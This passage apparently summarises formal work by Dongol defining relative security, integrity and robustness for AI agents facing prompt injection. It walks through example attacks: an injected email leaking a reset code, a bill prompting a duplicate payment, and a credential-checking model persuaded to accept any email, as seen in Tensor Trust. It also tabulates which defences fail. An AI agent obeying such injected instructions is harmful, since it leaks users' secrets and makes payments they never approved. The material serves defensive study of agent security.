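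Suppose an assistant's job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar is allowed under the definition, because it gives the attacker nothing that a real meeting request wouldn't. An injection that also gets the assistant to send a password reset code violates the definition, because no email would make the reference send the code.

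Dongol proves that every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. This holds however willingly the model obeys injections, so nobody has to analyse the model. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's responses.

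The proof also requires seven assumptions about the software around the model. These include that mediation is complete, that trusted software carries out the plan, that the attacker can't see refusals, and that a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content. A developer can therefore use the theorem to learn what follows from complete mediation, but not whether a product has it. The theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the reference to follow. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex usually run this way.

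A system can meet this definition and still be useless or have serious leaks. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, because the reference is equally useless. As an example of a leak, suppose the reference lets an attacker guess a PIN and replies only "right" or "wrong", while an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. The agent still passes, because for any two PINs, some guess to the reference would have told them apart. Dongol's stricter version rules this out by requiring the attacker's input to the reference to be independent of the secret.

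*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if the attacker can't cause a sequence of actions that the reference would never take, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If an injected instruction makes the agent send an extra payment, this violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. Changing the payee doesn't violate it, because an invoice that named the attacker as payee would have had the same effect. The weakness in that case is the plan to pay whoever the invoice names.

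Relative robustness is stricter still. Besides relative integrity, it requires the reference to reproduce each leak and the accompanying actions in the same runs. This matters when a model acts as a check. In one example, a support desk releases a customer's order details if a model judges that their email contains the right credential. An injection that persuades the model to accept any email passes the security and integrity tests, since a real customer would get the same reply, but fails the robustness test because one email now works for every customer.

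Dongol proves that this design is robust exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. No one knows how to prove that about a large language model. But if the model only extracts the credential and ordinary code compares it with the correct one, the proof holds whatever the model does. Such checks have failed in recorded games of Tensor Trust, where players protect accounts with written prompts. One short input gained access to 43 accounts. Dongol selected those accounts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how often such checks fail.

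The table gives some of the verdicts, all of which apply to simplified versions of the systems.

| Case | Security | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Bill that asks for an extra payment | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Support desk, model compares credentials | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Support desk, code compares credentials | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
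| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User approves one exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Monitor withdraws tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Approving one exact call is safe only against an attacker who can't observe timing. If the attacker can see when a message arrives, the delay may reveal whether a secret matches the approved text.

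Withdrawing tools can also stop legitimate work. An agent that loses its payment tool when it opens a bill can't pay that bill. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers keeps the agent useful and blocks payments to strangers, but an injection could still get it to pay a known biller twice.
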